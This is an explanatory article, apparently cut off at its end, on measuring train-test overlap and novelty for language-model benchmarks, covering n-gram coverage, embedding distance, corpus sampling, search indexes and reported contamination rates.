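# Measuring how far a test set lies from a language model's training data

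## What distance from training data means

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text, its training data, to continue whatever text it receives. To find out what a model can do, evaluators give it a test set, a fixed list of questions or tasks with known answers, and publish the share it gets right. This score doesn't show whether the questions were unlike anything in the training data, yet readers tend to take it as a measure of generalisation, which *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) informally defines as the ability to handle situations unlike those met before.

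*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. Their scores alone can't show which student did which. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved all 10 problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of the more recent ones. Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain so large a drop, though ten problems is a tiny sample and the newer ones may have been harder.

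Before models learned from the web, whoever designed an evaluation generally chose both the training set and the test set, and could keep them separate. Now developers choose the training data and often keep it private, while other people write the tests and often publish them online, where later web crawls can collect them. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the flagship models of 30 developers as of September 2024 and found that outsiders had enough information to judge the overlap between training and test data for only 9 of them.

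When the training data is open, anyone can measure directly how far the test lies from it. This comparison covers only what the model was trained on. *On the Measure of Intelligence* distinguishes "system-centric" generalisation, in which the situation is new to the system, from a stricter "developer-aware" kind, in which it must also be new to the people who built the system. A search of the training text would not reveal that a developer had tuned the model with a particular test in mind.

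### Wording and meaning

Two texts can be similar in wording or in meaning, and each kind of similarity has its own measure. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or n consecutive tokens, the words and word-pieces into which a model splits its text. The logic-puzzle clue "The baker lives next to the owner of the parrot" has ten words, so it contains nine 2-grams ("the baker", "baker lives" and so on) and eight 3-grams. "Whoever keeps the parrot has the baker as a neighbour" states the same fact, but it shares only two 2-grams with the clue, "the baker" and "the parrot", and no 3-grams. A search for shared 3-grams would therefore miss the similarity in meaning. It would also wrongly match the clue with "The baker lives next to the owner of the ferret", which shares seven of its eight 3-grams with the clue but states a different fact.

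N-gram coverage measures verbatim overlap as the share of a test item's words that lie inside word sequences also found in the training text.

Researchers use embeddings to measure how close texts are in meaning. An embedding is a vector, a long list of numbers, that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. We can picture each vector as an arrow from a common starting point. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A good embedding model should give the two parrot sentences nearly the same direction. It will probably put the ferret sentence close by as well, because it has the same subject and form, and this is a persistent weakness of the measure. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched a training corpus for disguised copies of test questions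 in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They used embeddings to find candidate pairs, then had a language model judge them, and found that high similarity between embeddings did not imply that two problems had the same core.

### One item against a whole corpus

The distance between two sentences is easy to define, but a test item (one question or passage from the test set) has to be compared with a whole reference corpus, meaning the training data or whatever part of it the comparison uses. The corpus may contain billions of texts, so the distances to them must be reduced to a single number. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), a study of creativity in AI agents, compares several measures of how new an agent's latest attempt is: the distance to the closest earlier attempt, the distance to the centre of all earlier attempts, and the average distance to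 them.

The closest text matters most when measuring how far a test item lies from training data. Suppose a corpus of one million texts contains an exact copy of the item, at distance 0, and every other text lies at distance 0.8 (invented numbers). Removing the copy raises the average distance only from 0.7999992 to 0.8, even though the copy is the one text that would let a model recall the answer. The nearest-neighbour distance, which is the distance to the closest text in the corpus, rises from 0 to 0.8. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, took the same approach for images, scoring each test image by its highest similarity to any training image.

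Because the distance is measured to the closest match, adding texts to the corpus can only reduce it or leave it unchanged. Searching only part of the training data therefore gives an upper limit on the true distance. Searching all of it is possible for small open models but requires a lot of storage. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compares texts with the complete pretraining corpora of the SmolLM models, cut into passages of 512 tokens, and the embeddings and their index take up about 20 terabytes.

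The distance of a whole test set is a different quantity from the distance of a single item. *InfoSynth* (2026) defines the novelty of a benchmark as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its embeddings and those of existing datasets, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. This single number is useful for judging, for example, whether a new collection of programming problems differs from existing ones, but it is a poor guide to individual items. If 190 items in a set of 200 are wholly new and 10 are copies, the set could score as novel overall, though a model could answer the 10 from memory. Conversely, a set can have an unusual mix of subjects while every item in it has a close relative in the corpus. Mayilvahanan and colleagues avoid losing this information by describing the set with the full list of per-item values. The list can still be summarized with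 a median or a histogram, and the ten copies can be identified because they have the smallest distances.

### Why "out-of-distribution" has no natural boundary

Researchers call a text in-distribution for a model when it could plausibly have come from the source that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution when that is unlikely. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for detecting unusual inputs, counts a text *x* as out-of-distribution when *p*(*x*) < ε, where *p* is the probability density of the source and ε is a threshold. The definition does not specify ε, so it does not fix a boundary between the two categories. Evaluations of such methods typically set the cut-off so that 95% of held-out texts from the source are classed as in-distribution. About one in twenty is therefore classed as out-of-distribution despite coming from that source.

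Fixing the figure at 95% does not settle which texts fall outside. For a bell curve, one can cut off both tails, one tail, or a thin slice from the middle and still keep 95% of the probability. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that low density, which seems the obvious criterion, depends on how the data are represented. A three-dimensional bell curve is densest at its centre in ordinary coordinates, but if the same points are described by radius and angles, the density at the centre is zero. Both descriptions contain the same information, so even a perfect estimate of the density would not settle which points are rare. Two embedding models likewise give different descriptions of the same texts, and neither is a neutral basis for deciding which texts are rare.

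Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that, in more than 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the region that the training points enclose. Embeddings usually have several hundred dimensions or more, so using this region to define distance would class nearly every new text as outside the training data, including texts from the same source.

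Web-scale training makes distance harder to define because the training mixture is usually opaque, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, and it is hard to say which kinds of text it covers. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a toy model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so typos are out-of-distribution almost by construction. The same can't be said of a model trained on internet forums, where typos are common.

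Research on images shows most clearly that whether a test set is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the training corpus. ImageNet-Sketch is a set of drawings intended to be OOD for models trained on ImageNet's photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 0.04% of the sketches had near-duplicates in the ImageNet training set, compared with 3.1% in LAION-400M, a web-scale collection on which later models trained. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed visual styles other than photographs from LAION data and trained models on what was left. It concluded that in-domain examples explained a significant portion of the original performance, and that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

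The claim "these puzzles are out-of-distribution" is incomplete unless it specifies a corpus, a measure and a threshold. A complete claim could be that each puzzle lies farther from its nearest neighbour in the published training data, by cosine distance under a named embedding model, than 95% of comparable held-out puzzles do. Other people can check that claim and object to any part of it.

Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to measuring distance at all, including in their own work. Developers may no longer aim for out-of-distribution generalisation. They can try to include every common task in the training data, and a model that handles those tasks is useful however it does so. This seems right for a buyer who needs exactly the tasks on the test, and the score alone may be enough for them. But the objection does not justify inferring from the score how the model will do on tasks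 that nobody put in the training data, and that inference is the reason for measuring distance.

### Too close, or far away

People measure distance from training data for two purposes, and evidence that serves one of them can be worthless for the other.

Some researchers measure distance to find contamination, the presence of test items or duplicates of them in the training data, so they look for items that are too close. *DCR* (2025) counts a benchmark as contaminated at the level of meaning when some training text reaches a preset similarity to some item. Its example is a loose match between a benchmark sentence that names Donald Trump as the 47th president and a training text that reports Kamala Harris's defeat in 2024. Others would require at least a rewording of the question itself. Under either standard, a person can read a match and decide whether it counts. A match may be harmless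 if it is only a stock phrase, such as the law-school exam stem "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the", which Zhang and colleagues give as an example. But once someone has found a real copy, it is just as strong evidence of contamination even if the measure was crude or the corpus incomplete.

Others want to show that the test items are novel, meaning far from everything the model trained on. An empty search result is weak support for this claim, because the search may have missed the relevant part of the corpus. For example, Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of the reasoning benchmark MuSR in the later-stage training data of the open model Olmo 3 or in their sample of its pretraining data, but the sample covered only 1% of that data.

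The measure may also miss a match, because translations and paraphrases share few n-grams with the original. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that solution fragments, forum discussions and synthetic data can still point toward an answer after developers have deleted every exact copy of the question. In an experiment in Liu (2025), *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, researchers trained a model, listed texts that it could complete word for word from their openings, deleted those texts from the training data and trained again from scratch. When they removed only exact copies, the new model still completed about 40% of the texts. A much stricter filter, which removed any sequence that shared even a short n-gram with a listed text, reduced this to about 1%. Some of the texts the model could still complete had near-duplicates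 that the filter could not detect, and others were predictable, such as a list that runs "Part I, Part II, Part III".

A test item can also be new but follow a pattern that is common in the training data. Angulo and colleagues describe word problems whose template is so common in training that a model can skip the intended reasoning, but often fails when the names or numbers change. Searching the training data for copies of these items won't find them, because no copies exist. Angulo and colleagues decline to set a universal threshold for such cases because it depends on what the test is supposed to measure.

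A test item can have no match in the training data and still be in-distribution. Documents held out before training, for example, have no match there apart from duplicates, but they come from the same source as the training data and so are in-distribution by construction. To support a claim of novelty, researchers therefore need evidence, besides the absence of a match, that their search would have found a disguised copy if one existed and that the items lie farther from the training data than ordinary held-out text does.

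### The running example

Suppose a research group has written 200 new logic puzzles, each about 80 tokens long, to test a model whose training data is open. The example and all its numbers are invented. The group wants to say that a good score shows reasoning the model could not have copied, so it must first find out how far the puzzles lie from anything in the training data.

Logic puzzles from a test set can end up in a model's training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a published logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in one of the datasets that Olmo 3's developers used for training. The developers have since corrected the error.

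The group also has a calibration set of 999 puzzles from the same source as the training puzzles, which the developers held out of training. Their distances provide a baseline for judging new puzzles. If a typical held-out puzzle lies 0.20 from its nearest neighbour (an invented figure), a new puzzle at 0.21 is unremarkable, even if its author believes it is original. Using 999 puzzles gives round percentages, because a further puzzle from that source is equally likely to take any of 1,000 places in the ranking by distance, ties aside. The 999 must be absent from the training data. If copies of some of them remain there, their distances shrink towards zero, the ordinary range extends downwards, and new puzzles look more remote by comparison than they are.

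## Choosing the training data to compare with

N-gram coverage and nearest-neighbour distance both compare a test item with a reference corpus, so both change when the corpus does. Ideally, the corpus would contain every text the model trained on and nothing else, but outsiders can't assemble that for most models. Even when a developer publishes all the training data, the corpus can easily omit some of it, because developers train language models in several stages on different data. Zhang and colleagues note that public reports often don't specify which stages and datasets count as the training set, and that developers' internal records may be no better.

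### What each stage contains

Olmo 3 is a useful guide to the stages because the Allen Institute for AI released the data for all of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, in which the model learned to continue up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, code, academic PDFs and similar text. This is what most people mean by training data, and it makes up more than 95% of the base model's training tokens. A search that left out this data would miss any forum thread or puzzle site from which the model might have learned a similar puzzle.

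The developers released the pretraining data in two forms. The pool is the 9 trillion tokens they collected and cleaned. The mix is the roughly 6 trillion tokens they selected for training. To make the mix, they left out some of the worst pages and repeated some of the best up to seven times. The mix is the better reference corpus because a match in the pool may be a page the model never saw.

In midtraining, the second stage, the model trained on another 100 billion tokens, chosen to improve its mathematics, code, question answering and reasoning. That is under 2% of the total, but much of it resembles test questions far more closely than an ordinary web page does. For the TinyMATH dataset, the developers generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 in the MATH benchmark's training set. Flan, a collection that puts benchmark questions into templates, made up 5% of the midtraining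 mix. Before cleaning the midtraining sources, Ettinger and colleagues found complete validation or test sets in them. Some of the other sources contain worked reasoning about puzzles, so a search of the pretraining data alone could easily overstate how far the 200 logic puzzles lie from the model's training data.

A short third stage trains the model to handle long documents, using 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on the model's size. Spiesberger and colleagues left this data out of their search. This probably matters little for puzzles of 80 tokens, though a long PDF can include exam questions or benchmark examples in an appendix.

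Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on prompts paired with good answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Reinforcement learning gives it problems to attempt and rewards good answers. The datasets for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without first writing out its reasoning, hold about 2 million prompts with answers, 260,000 preference pairs and 169,000 reinforcement-learning prompts. Leaving them out saves very little work and could miss copied test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found the copied ZebraLogic puzzles in the reinforcement-learning set and found none in the preference data. Logic puzzles suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answer.

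Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, which is another reason to search the late stages in full. They therefore focused on removing test questions from the midtraining and long-context data, so their cleaning gives little assurance about the pretraining data. It gives no assurance about a new test set, because their tool looked only for the benchmarks in their own evaluation suite.

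Post-training data also differs between versions of the same model. Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning, has its own datasets for all three kinds of post-training. The reference corpus has to match the version being tested, and it should include the data used to train any earlier checkpoint that version started from.

### Corpora that anyone can search

Few developers release all of this. Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3 with three other model families they class as fully open: Marin, Apertus and K2-V2. The Allen Institute also published the data for its earlier models. *Dolma* (2024) documents the three-trillion-token corpus behind the first OLMo family, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) came with separate pretraining and midtraining mixes.

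Anyone with enough storage can download these corpora, but searching them quickly requires an index. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an index for exact-match search over 46 terabytes of text and made it public through a web page and an API.

| Corpus | Contents | In the index of Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 1.3 TB of pretraining text from EleutherAI | Yes |
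| DCLM-baseline | 17 TB of filtered web text for pretraining | Yes |
| Common Crawl, January to March 2025 | 28 TB of text from three general web crawls | Yes |
| Dolma | 3 trillion tokens, the pretraining data of the first OLMo models | No |
| OLMo 2 mixes | Pretraining and midtraining data of OLMo 2 | No |
| Dolma 3 and Dolci | About 6 trillion tokens of pretraining data, plus every later stage of Olmo 3 | No |

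A test set's distance from a corpus shows how far it lies from a model's training data only if the model trained on that corpus. The three Common Crawl snapshots, for example, are not the training set of any particular model, though developers use such crawls to build training sets.

### What a sample misses

Embedding a corpus takes far more computation than indexing its words, so researchers who want to compare meanings often embed only a random sample of the pretraining data. The sample can miss a test item's duplicates, especially if there are few of them. If the corpus contains *m* duplicates of an item and the sample includes each text independently with probability *p*, the sample misses all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*m* and contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

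A 1% sample has a 1 − 0.99^*m* chance of including at least one of an item's *m* duplicates, which is about 4% for 4 duplicates and 63% for 100. An item needs 299 duplicates for the chance to reach 95%. Larger samples do better, but they still usually miss an item with only a few duplicates. The Olmo 3 developers offer ready-made samples of 150 billion pretraining tokens and 10 billion midtraining tokens, roughly 2.5% and 10% of the full mixes, and the table includes both rates.

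| Sample | 1 duplicate | 4 duplicates | 20 duplicates | 100 duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 18% | 63% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 88% | over 99.9% |

Searching only a sample of the training data can make test items look farther from that data than they are, but never closer. Suppose 10 puzzles in a hypothetical test set of 200 have 4 duplicates each in the pretraining data. The chance that a random 1% sample contains none of the 40 duplicates is 0.99^40, or about 67%, in which case all ten puzzles would wrongly appear to be new.

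The formula also assumes that the sample draws texts individually. If it draws whole websites and all 100 duplicates are on one site, the sample includes either all of them or none, and the chance of finding any falls back to 1%. Repetition in the training mix helps a little, since a page with seven scattered copies has a 6.8% chance of appearing in a 1% sample.

The group can remove part of the bias by measuring its 999 calibration puzzles against the same sample, because their distances will be too large as well. This makes the typical distances comparable, but it doesn't help find rare duplicates, since a puzzle whose only close match is outside the sample gets the same distance as a puzzle with no close match.

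Spiesberger and colleagues drew their 1% sample to preserve the proportions of the sources. A group with a narrow test set, such as one of puzzles, can instead embed all of the pretraining data from the parts where puzzles are most likely to occur, and search the rest for exact wording. The resulting distances are still upper limits, but they should be tighter.

### Which part of the item to compare

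A test item may include instructions, a passage to read, a question, answer choices and a solution, and the measured distance depends on which of these are compared. Xu and colleagues searched for the question alone, or for the passage in tests of reading comprehension. A question is usually long enough to identify an item, whereas an answer may be a single number that occurs on millions of pages. A large majority of the questions they found in the corpora appeared with the correct answer. Copies that include the answer are more serious, but a search for the question alone doesn't distinguish them, so someone has to check the surrounding text.

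When comparing embeddings, it helps to format the test item like the training text. For MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems, Spiesberger and colleagues compared problems and solutions separately with the pretraining data. For the post-training data, where an entry is typically a prompt with its response, they joined each problem to its solution before comparing them with the data.

The first version of the Olmo 3 developers' cleaning tool mishandled DROP, a reading benchmark that asks short questions about a passage, so they went on to match passages, questions and answers separately. A match on the question counted most, and they used the passage or answer as supporting evidence when the question was short or had been edited. For multiple-choice tests they matched the full text of the answers, because the labels A to D match almost anything. Separate matching also suits templated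 collections such as Flan, which can reproduce each field of a benchmark item exactly but put other words between the fields.

A passage and its question can also differ in how close they are to the training data. The reading benchmark SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so a model's training data probably includes the passages even if it doesn't include the questions. A single figure for the whole item would hide this difference.

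Stock phrases are a larger problem when all the items share one, because it can make every item look familiar. Suppose each of the 200 puzzles opens with the same 30-token instruction, which is common on puzzle websites. Every 80-token puzzle would then have an n-gram coverage of at least 37.5% (30/80), even if all its clues were new. The instruction would also tend to move the puzzles' embeddings closer to those of other puzzles that begin the same way.

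The model will read the instruction during the test, and a familiar format may affect its score, so stripping the instruction before measuring is an imperfect remedy. Ettinger and colleagues found the whole of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, in their midtraining sources, yet the model scored better on it after training on the cleaned data. Marin's developers had seen the same thing, and Ettinger and colleagues cite their explanation that the leaked copies were in a different format from the test.

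It seems best for the group to take its main measurement on the clues and the question, then repeat it with the instruction included and again with the solution added. The calibration puzzles need the same treatment each time, because if only the new puzzles lost their instruction, part of their extra distance would come from the difference in format.

### When the training data is closed

When a model's training data is private, researchers can compare the test set with a public corpus instead, assuming that the developer trained on much the same web text. Xu and colleagues searched three such corpora for 24 benchmarks and found non-trivial overlap for 12. A match shows that the item was available to a developer who used the same pages, but not that the developer kept the page after filtering, or even that the page existed when the model was trained.

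A failure to match is even weaker evidence, because private training data includes text that no crawl contains. Developers license data, commission human-written examples and generate synthetic ones. Zhang and colleagues also note that when evaluators send test questions to a company's model, the company may store them and use them to train later models. Comparison with a public corpus can therefore show, at most, that the puzzles lie far from public web text.

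Other researchers look for traces of the training data in the model's behaviour. The simplest measure is perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of *N* tokens it is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Using perplexity as a substitute for distance assumes that a text is easy to predict because the model has seen it or something close to it.

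That assumption is doubtful, because a text can be predictable for other reasons. The later tokens of a long text are easier to predict because they have more context behind them. A new puzzle in plain, conventional English may get a lower perplexity than an old one in an eccentric style. A model that can solve a logic puzzle will also find the last line of the solution easy to predict without having seen it, because that line follows from the clues. Perplexity therefore already reflects some of the ability that the model's score is meant to measure, which makes it harder to tell whether distance explains the score.

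Zhang and colleagues review some more specific tests. One gives the model the name of a dataset and the start of an item, and checks whether the model completes it. Another examines the least probable words in a text, on the hypothesis that an unseen text is likely to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability. A third uses the order of the items, because a model trained on a published test file may have memorised it. These tests assume that the item occurred often enough in training to leave a trace, and that the developer hasn't trained the model to hide it. They can help check a developer's claims, but a negative result gives little information about distance, and the tests may not detect a paraphrase in the training data.

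The remaining substitute is the developer's own account of the overlap, but outsiders must take both the account and its method on trust. Of the nine developers that passed the 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues, four had released their training data. The other five, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple, had published an analysis of overlap or an account of how they filtered out test questions. Google did not pass because it gave too little detail about its method, and the remaining 20 had published no analysis. The survey checked only whether a developer had explained its method, not whether the method was good. Most developers who looked for overlap compared runs of tokens, while OpenAI compared characters for GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues proposed a common protocol, and a few developers showed interest, but they couldn't get it widely adopted.

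A later survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies and concluded that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its evaluations. The average score for overall transparency fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41. The two surveys used different criteria and different sets of companies, so they don't show that reporting on overlap got worse. The models assessed included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), which collects the reports behind the index. All three companies have since released newer flagship models.

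A 2026 review of published cleaning methods by Spiesberger and colleagues is more recent but narrower, covering releases from seven developers. Every method the developers named compares wording, and the n-gram lengths they reported are between 10 and 20 units. Google mentioned a semantic method for Gemini 2.5 but didn't name it or explain how it worked. For newer releases, developers either didn't mention cleaning or referred readers to the documents of older models. Even a developer that reports zero overlap after n-gram cleaning has usually ruled out only copies that share long runs of words with the test.

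## Measuring n-gram coverage

N-gram coverage counts a shared run of words only if it is at least N words long. Without this minimum, nearly every item would score close to 1, because almost all its words occur somewhere in the corpus.

### From text to a number

The procedure has five steps:

1. Normalise the item and the corpus in the same way, for example by putting both in lower case and removing punctuation.
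2. Split both into words, or into tokens.
3. From each position in the item, find the longest run that also occurs in the corpus.
4. Mark every word that lies inside a run of at least N words.
5. Divide the number of marked words by the number of words in the item.

In symbols, let the item have *L* words, and let ℓᵢ be the length of the longest run that starts at word *i* and occurs in the corpus. Then

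coverage(N) = (1/*L*) × (number of words *j* for which some *i* ≤ *j* has ℓᵢ ≥ N and *i* + ℓᵢ > *j*).

The first condition on ℓᵢ requires the run to be long enough, and the second requires it to reach word *j*.

Suppose a test set contains the invented item "the red fox sleeps under the old stone bridge tonight". The longest runs of its words that appear in the corpus are "the red fox" and "under the old stone bridge". The words "sleeps" and "tonight" also appear in the corpus, but never next to the words beside them in this item.

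| Word | the | red | fox | sleeps | under | the | old | stone | bridge | tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run from here | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Covered at N = 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Covered at N = 5 | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

At N = 3, both runs count and coverage is 0.8. At N = 5, only the second run counts and coverage is 0.5. At N = 8, coverage is 0 because no run is that long. Raising N never increases coverage. An item with fewer than N words always scores 0, even if the corpus contains all of it, so N = 13 would be useless for a ten-word clue.

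Without normalisation, a change in formatting, whitespace or even case can end a run, as Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) warn in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, which measured how much of various song lyrics appears in web text. But the corpus has to be normalised before it is indexed, and the public index of Xu and colleagues is case-sensitive. Normalisation may not always help, either. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, suspect that it made contamination harder to detect on one trivia benchmark.

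The choice between words and tokens also affects the result, since eight tokens usually make a shorter run than eight words. Each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and two tokenizers can split the same sentence differently, so the item and the index should share one. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) searched for text from one model in an index that used another model's tokenizer, and they caution that the search may have missed some passages that were in the training data.

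### Searching trillions of tokens

The third step needs the most computing resources. Reading through the whole corpus for each query would take far too long, and a precomputed table of n-gram counts soon becomes too large. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of a 5-gram table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens as 28 terabytes, and the size grows almost exponentially with n.

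Their search engine, infini-gram, instead uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. In the five-word corpus "the fox saw the dog", the order is "dog" (position 5), "fox saw the dog" (2), "saw the dog" (3), "the dog" (4) and "the fox saw the dog" (1), so the array is 5, 2, 3, 4, 1. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, as with the two occurrences of "the" at the end of this list. A program can count them by finding the first and last entries of the block. Because the list is sorted, it can find each entry by repeatedly halving the range left to search. With 1.4 trillion positions, each search takes about 40 halvings.

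The index takes 7 bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the array. Liu and colleagues built one for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on a single machine with 128 processor cores. With that index, finding the count of an n-gram of any length takes under 20 milliseconds on average. Their indexes cover 5 trillion tokens in total. A special marker separates the documents, so a match can't span two of them.

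At 7 bytes per token, an index of Olmo 3's six-trillion-token pretraining mix would take about 42 terabytes. Once the index exists, a program can find the longest run from every position with at most two queries per token, because the longest run from one position can't end earlier than the longest run from the position before it. The invented set of 200 new puzzles and 999 calibration puzzles, at 80 tokens each, would need up to about 192,000 queries, which would take a little over an hour at 20 milliseconds per query.

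Xu and colleagues reduced the storage with an FM-index, a structure common in bioinformatics. Their system, infini-gram mini, keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array. It replaces the text with the Burrows–Wheeler transform, which lists, in suffix-array order, the character that precedes each position in the text. The index gives common characters shorter codes, and a program can recover the original text from it by stepping backwards one character at a time. A search processes the query from its last character to its first and narrows the block of matching positions at each step.

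The whole index is 0.44 times the size of the text, so 46 terabytes of text need about 20 terabytes. Searching this smaller index takes longer. Xu and colleagues report that counting a 50-character string takes an average of 0.4 seconds in the Pile and 1.7 seconds in DCLM-baseline, where a 1,000-character string takes 25 seconds. This is fast enough for a few thousand checks, but slow for tracing the longest run from every position of every item.

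Another structure, the automaton, uses more storage to make searches faster. It is a network of states that a program follows one token at a time. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) built one in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*. A single pass through a test item gives the length of the longest match ending at each token, and the time this takes does not depend on the size of the corpus. However, the automaton needs 29 bytes per corpus token, or nearly 10 terabytes for the 334 billion tokens of the Pile.

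### What exact search finds in benchmarks

To look for contamination, Xu and colleagues took the 50-character string that starts at each word of a test item and computed the share of these strings that occur in the corpus. They called an item clean if the share was under 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for eight of their 24 benchmarks. Its last two columns are for web crawls from early 2025.

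| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | CC-2025-05 | CC-2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| SQuAD (reading; passages only) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
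| AIME-2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A benchmark's contamination rate depends on which crawl is searched. The rate for SQuAD is 2.7% in one crawl and 33.0% in another from the same few months. Rates for small benchmarks are also unstable because each problem counts for so much. The 10% for AIME-2024 is three problems out of 30, so one more match would raise it by about three percentage points.

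Xu and colleagues used a language model to check a matching passage for each dirty item. It classed only 1% to 3% of the matches as false positives, mostly for very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?" Most of the GSM8K matches in the January crawl came from a single derived dataset. That dataset reuses the questions but puts deliberate mistakes in the solutions, so a model that memorised those pages could learn the wrong answers.

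The suspicious band is harder to interpret. In the same crawl, 14 of 1,000 sampled items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, were dirty and 357 were suspicious. Many of its tasks reuse the same wording, which could produce partial matches without any copying, but edited copies could also produce them. The share of suspicious items isn't enough to distinguish these cases, and logic puzzles are likely to raise the same problem.

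### Other ways to summarise the matches

The simplest alternative to coverage, computed from the same search results, is the share of an item's n-grams that the corpus does not contain. The corpus contains four of the fox sentence's eight 3-grams ("the red fox", "under the old", "the old stone" and "old stone bridge"), so half are unseen. Five of its six 5-grams are unseen. Coverage at the same lengths was 0.8 and 0.5, which makes the sentence look much more familiar.

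The two summaries differ because a long run contains many n-grams. Singh and colleagues point out that a matching run of nine tokens contains two 8-grams, while a run of eight contains only one, so the longer run counts double in a share of n-grams. In coverage, the runs count as nine tokens and eight. Merrill and colleagues plot the unseen share for every n at once. The resulting novelty curve shows at what length a text stops resembling the corpus, which a single coverage value does not show.

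A second alternative is to keep only the longest match, which in the fox sentence is five words out of ten, or 0.5. The longest match has to come from one passage, whereas coverage adds up fragments that may come from unrelated documents. Ten common phrases can therefore cover an entire item that nobody has written before. Singh and colleagues introduced this longest-match measure partly because of templated phrases such as "is to the left of the red ball", which might appear in a logic puzzle.

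Neither of these takes account of how often a phrase occurs. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, count the occurrences *c*(*g*) of each of an item's *m* n-grams, using 6-grams, and take the logarithm of the average:

log((1/*m*) Σ *c*(*g*ᵢ)).

This score measures how densely the corpus represents the item's wording, but it detects copies poorly. If an item occurs exactly once in the corpus and its 6-grams occur nowhere else, every count is 1 and the score is log 1 = 0. In an example with invented counts, the fox sentence's 3-gram "under the old" occurs 5,000 times in the corpus, the other three matching 3-grams occur 1,000 times in total, and the remaining four never occur. The average count is 750 and its natural logarithm is 6.6, so the sentence scores far higher than a verbatim copy, mostly because it contains one common phrase. The score is undefined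 if nothing matches.

Haller and colleagues used the measure to test whether perplexity can substitute for a search of the training data. They altered a set of true and false statements with typos, unusual word order and translation, then compared the average perplexity of each altered set with its average count score. The correlation was −0.69, so rarer wording tended to have higher perplexity. But this correlation was calculated from only about a dozen averages, so it is weak evidence about any single item.

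The last variant turns the counts into a probability. For each word, Liu and colleagues find the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus, and compute how often the actual next word follows it:

*P*(next word) = count(run followed by next word) / count(run).

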